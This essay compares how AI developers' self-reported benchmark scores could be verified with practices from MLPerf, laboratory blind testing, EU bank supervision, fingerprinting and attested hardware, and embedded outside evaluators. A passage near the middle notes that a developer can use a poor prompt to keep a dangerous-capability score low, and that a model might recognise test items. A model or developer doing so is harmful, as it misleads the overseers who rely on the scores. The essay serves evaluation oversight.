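When a developer publishes a score or a loss, readers have to trust that it ran the named model on the agreed items in the agreed way. Hardware makers, chemical laboratories and banks need the same trust when they test themselves, and they work under enforced rules, some of which would also suit AI developers.

### MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure the speed of AI hardware and software, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Chipmakers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v1.1 Results* (2021) explains that everyone in the closed division uses the same reference model, while the open division allows other models. Unlike an ordinary AI benchmark, the closed division holds the model constant and measures the hardware and software that run it.

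A participant could gain speed by giving up quality, for example by rounding the model's weights more coarsely, so the closed division requires accuracy to stay above 99% or 99.9% of a target, depending on the benchmark. In training tests, a checker compares each submission with the reference version and catches any that learns suspiciously fast, according to Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction*. MLPerf's *Submission Guidelines* also require extra compliance runs in the closed division, but not in the open division. Open results can show what a clever method achieves, but they are a poor basis for ranking machines.

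The timetable prevents other kinds of gaming. Under the general rules MLPerf used in 2024, the organisers normally settle the model 20 weeks before the deadline and stop changing the benchmark's code 4 weeks before. For tests of trained models, they release the random seeds that generate the test requests only a week before the deadline. Participants upload encrypted results, and everyone receives a summary half an hour after the deadline, so nobody sees a competitor's figure before submitting.

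Competitors then check each other's submissions. Every submission includes the code, the logs and a description of the machine. Participants have a week to file objections, and the review committee spends the next two weeks settling them and collecting corrections. Each participating company has one vote, even on its own submission, and outsiders vote only to break a tie. A two-thirds majority can exclude a submission it considers deceptive. The committee may let an error stand if it changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, provided the company fixes it next time.

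Competitors have the expertise to spot a trick and a reason to look for one. But they might also be lenient with each other, which is a bigger risk when only a handful of companies take part. The rules also let a company withdraw any of its results until 19 days after the deadline, long after it has seen everyone else's. That probably encourages companies to enter, but it means the published table can lack the worst results, much as AI developers leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly.

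Some companies also face an audit. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* describes a session of at least four hours in which the auditor logs into the machine, checks the hardware and software against the submission, and picks tests to repeat. The new result should be within 2% of the old one. To check whether the software has stored the answers in advance, the auditor can have the company damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. Software that runs the model then gives bad answers at about the same speed as before, so answers that stay good didn't come from the model.

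The number of errors these checks catch is unknown, because the committee's deliberations are confidential and MLPerf deletes the private submissions after the next round. The results also can't show whether the rules reduce the spread between participants, because participants test different machines.

MLPerf also has rules about what companies may say about their results. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a footnote with the benchmark's version, the division and the source of the figure. A company that skipped the review must add that MLCommons has not verified the result. AI developers could adopt this rule with almost no effort, and readers would at least know which scores someone had checked.

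### Blind samples in laboratories

Chemical and medical laboratories check their own accuracy through proficiency testing. An organiser prepares a batch of samples, makes sure they are practically identical and sends them to the laboratories, which report what they find without knowing the right answer. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets the requirements for organisers, including precautions against laboratories colluding or falsifying results.

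The organiser usually converts each result into a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers tolerable. Suppose a water sample contains 50 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 4. A laboratory that reports 53 has a z-score of 0.75, which is acceptable. A result of 59 gives 2.25, and a score between 2 and 3 is a warning. A result of 64 gives 3.5, and a laboratory that scores 3 or more should find the cause and correct it.

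The organiser can fix σ in advance, based on how accurate the measurement needs to be, so if most laboratories measure lead badly, most of them fail. The EBA instead derives its limits from the spread of the banks' own results, so the more the banks disagree, the further a bank's result can be from the others without being flagged. Under that rule, risk figures for the Bayer shares that differed by a factor of three were not flagged.

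AI developers could all test the same anchor model and calculate z-scores for their results. In the government institutes' first joint exercise, Singapore's initial score for Llama-3.1 on school mathematics was 89.9%. If an organiser had set the accepted score at 96% and σ at 2 points, Singapore's z-score would have been −3.05, enough to require a correction. After Singapore repaired its software, the z-score would have been 0.1. Choosing the accepted score is hard because a model has no true score independent of how it is tested. The organiser would have to define a reference harness and run it many times.

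A US medical laboratory that repeatedly fails on a test can lose legal permission to perform it. Laboratories may not discuss their results before the reporting deadline, and one that deliberately sends its sample to another laboratory for analysis can lose its licence. These restrictions keep the results independent. Otherwise, agreement between laboratories would mean little.

A laboratory can still take more care over a sample that it knows is a test. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone disguised test samples as ordinary urine samples from methadone clinics. Each of the 13 laboratories missed between 0% and 100% of the samples containing cocaine, and the study concluded that laboratories were more careful with samples they recognised as tests. Staff who run an AI test themselves know that it is a test, but an organiser could also submit some items through the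 developer's ordinary public service, where neither the staff nor, ideally, the model would recognise them, and compare the results.

### Supervisors who can demand changes

In the EU's bank exercise, Article 78 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks with approved internal models to submit results for the common portfolios at least once a year, and an EU regulation prescribes the templates. Unlike AI developers, these banks can't skip a bad year or choose how to present their figures. Clear instructions also seem to matter, since banks' valuations of currency positions came much closer together after the EBA clarified how to book them.

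National supervisors must investigate banks that differ significantly from their peers. If a bank's method clearly underestimates risk, and the difference does not come from its actual business, the supervisor must take corrective action. The directive forbids supervisors from using this power to push banks towards a preferred method or encourage herd behaviour. In practice, supervisors accept most explanations, as they did in the 2025 exercise.

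Inspectors have found far more. From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank carried out about 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 banks. It required corrections that raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount those models had produced. This is strong evidence that someone who can examine the model and its data will find problems that a comparison of outputs misses. It doesn't show that the banks had cheated, since many of the rules were open to interpretation.

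Banks also need permission to make important changes to an approved model. For credit risk, a 2014 EU regulation required permission for changes that included any that would lower a group's risk-weighted assets by 1.5%, or the part calculated by the model itself by 15%. An increase of the same size did not require permission on this basis, because supervisors worry mainly about changes that reduce the capital a bank must hold. The regulation also prohibited splitting one important change into several small ones. But approval covers only the models used to set capital, so banks could still revise the equations that turned a stress scenario into losses.

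AI developers update their models too often for it to be practical to ask permission each time. A rule could instead require a new full test whenever the score on a small set of check questions has changed by more than a stated amount since the last full test. That way, several small changes could together trigger a new test.

### Proving which model took the test

Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's models on site. AI developers guard their weights more closely, but cryptography can be used to prove some things about a model without revealing it.

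*A published fingerprint* is the simplest check. Before the organiser releases the items, the developer hashes its weights file with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, and publishes the string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same string. An auditor who later gets access to the file can recompute the string to see whether the file has changed. The developer should also fingerprint the system prompt, harness and sampling settings. Someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the published string, so the developer adds a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it.

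Fingerprinting a model takes little computation. A model with a trillion parameters at 16-bit precision takes up 2 terabytes, and hashing it at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. If the test items are written after the fingerprint's date, the fingerprint also rules out contamination by those exact items, which no outsider could otherwise prove. But it doesn't show that the reported score came from the fingerprinted model. A developer could also publish fingerprints of ten models and later reveal only the model that scored best, so the organiser has to allow only one fingerprint per entry.

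*Attested hardware* connects the fingerprint to the score. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. In a test, the steps would be:

1. The organiser publishes the harness, so that everyone can inspect it, and the developer loads it into the sealed area.
2. The harness loads the weights and checks them against the published fingerprint.
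3. It receives the encrypted test items, decrypts them and runs the model.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the fingerprints of the harness, the weights and the items, along with the score.
5. The organiser checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries to language models, and almost none for the largest models. However, the developer usually owns the machine and so has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract keys from Intel's and AMD's current secure processors and forge the statements those processors sign. Using a neutral data centre would reduce that risk. Agents are harder to test this way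 because their tools often run on other computers, outside the sealed area.

*A zero-knowledge proof* requires no trust in hardware. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The developer then runs the model on a test item and produces a short proof that the output follows from the item and the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

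These proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a text, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, 500 items would take about five days on one machine, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Long reasoning and agents' many steps would multiply that time. Pretraining loss is better suited to such proofs because it needs only one pass over each document and involves no random choices, harness or grader. Even then, the developer would prove the result of a slightly rounded copy of its model, because proof systems work with whole numbers.

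For now, spot checks may give the most assurance for the effort. An auditor visits the developer, confirms the model's fingerprint and re-runs a random sample of items. If the developer had faked 10% of its answers, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. Identical runs of an AI model can give different answers, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of faking. The auditor would have to repeat the item or check the probability the model assigns to the reported answer.

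None of these methods shows whether customers get the same model that was tested, which was the doubt about OpenAI's o3. To check this, the auditor would also have to fingerprint the weights on the developer's production servers at times the developer can't predict, or have those servers sign their answers in attested hardware. Proving which model was tested also doesn't show that the test elicited its full abilities. A developer that wants a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities can use a poor prompt and still prove that it tested the right model.

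### Keeping the questions usable

The organiser needs to keep the items out of the models' training data, and the developer needs to keep its weights private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat these as one problem, because a solution that protects only one side gives the other a reason to refuse.

In a self-run test, the items stop being secret once participants can read them. To make sure nobody reads them early, the organiser can send every developer the encrypted items in advance, wait until all the fingerprints are public, and then publish the key at a fixed hour. The developers return encrypted results before a common deadline, as MLPerf's participants do. A short deadline leaves little time to tune prompts to the questions, but it favours developers with the most spare computers, so the organiser might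 also limit how much computing each may use.

After that, the items are no longer safe to reuse, because the questions are in each developer's logs and it could train its next model on them, even by accident. Using each item once solves this but makes rounds harder to compare. With 500 fresh questions each time and an accuracy of 75%, the difference between the same model's scores in two rounds would have a standard error of 2.7 points from the choice of questions alone. A change of less than about 5 points could therefore be due to chance. Comparisons between developers in the same round aren't affected, since they all face the same questions. Running last year's models on this year's items would measure how much harder or easier the test has become. The EBA instead reuses many instruments, which keeps the years comparable but lets banks know roughly what to report.

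Attested hardware would let questions stay secret for longer, because the harness could return only the score. But the developer then couldn't see when a grader had rejected correct answers, as one did on SWE-Bench Pro. The organiser could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that developers could find such faults, though too late for that round.

Some faulty questions will need replacing during the test. The organiser has to drop a faulty question for every participant, because dropping it for only some would undo the benefit of a shared test. It should also decide whether to drop a question before it knows who would gain, because otherwise developers will tend to find flaws in the questions their own models got wrong. A reserve of spare questions, drawn at random from the same pool, avoids having to write new ones under pressure.

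### Who should run the tests

These checks make a self-run test more trustworthy but leave the developer in charge of it, which many researchers think is a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticising the standard practice where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

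The main argument for letting developers run the tests themselves is access. A developer can test a model months before release, turn off its safeguards and draw out its best performance without disclosing its secrets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators, by contrast, often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

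Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because a developer may already have used earlier versions internally, where some of the worst accidents could happen. Apollo Research wants outsiders to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it is an evaluation organisation that does this kind of work. Its argument is still sound, and it applies to frozen models too, because a test of one frozen version gives little information about the versions before it.

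Confidentiality is a concern, though perhaps a smaller one than developers suggest. METR, the evaluation group that examined Anthropic's research speed-up, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Outside testing also needs money from someone other than the developer. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. A public tester is free of the developers'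 commercial interests, but it can be short of money and exposed to political pressure.

Evaluators can be more or less independent of the companies they assess. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that embedded evaluators should control what they publish, do no other significant business with the companies they assess, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also says companies should bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This last condition may be the most useful for comparing developers, because disagreement between evaluators is the only direct sign of how much a result depends on who ran the test.

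### What developers have promised and what exists

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Some of this is already happening. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements, using Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing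 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
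| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can have confidential details removed | Own report; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce matters because unreleased models are the main reason to have evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings, but the public will see only findings about models it can already use. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

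Critics consider OpenAI's programme much weaker than the promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to give assessors more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

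Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. This arrangement suits a search for unknown problems, because each team can pursue what it knows best, but it produces no common measurement. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic than Transluce finds at OpenAI, the cause could be the models, the evaluators or the access each company gave them. Embedded evaluators could contribute more to a comparison by auditing a shared self-run test. They would need only the fingerprint, the logs and permission to repeat some items.

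The organisation that might set up such a test is still being planned. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported a tentative name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch.

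The proposed authority is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide who qualifies as an auditor. The planners disagree about whether it should also test models itself. Some want it to because they think the government's centre lacks the resources.

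The plan leaves out much of what makes the older schemes work. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Membership is also undecided, and 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that the first assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models. Competitors in MLPerf enforce rules on each other without a government, but a bad result there only makes a member's system look slow. A safety test could delay a product worth billions, so a developer would have far more reason to leave the new body.

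Governments have gone somewhat further on paper. California has passed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The governor recommended compulsory independent testing in November, but so far it is only a recommendation. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, have accepted some independent testing under the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration backed by six governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.
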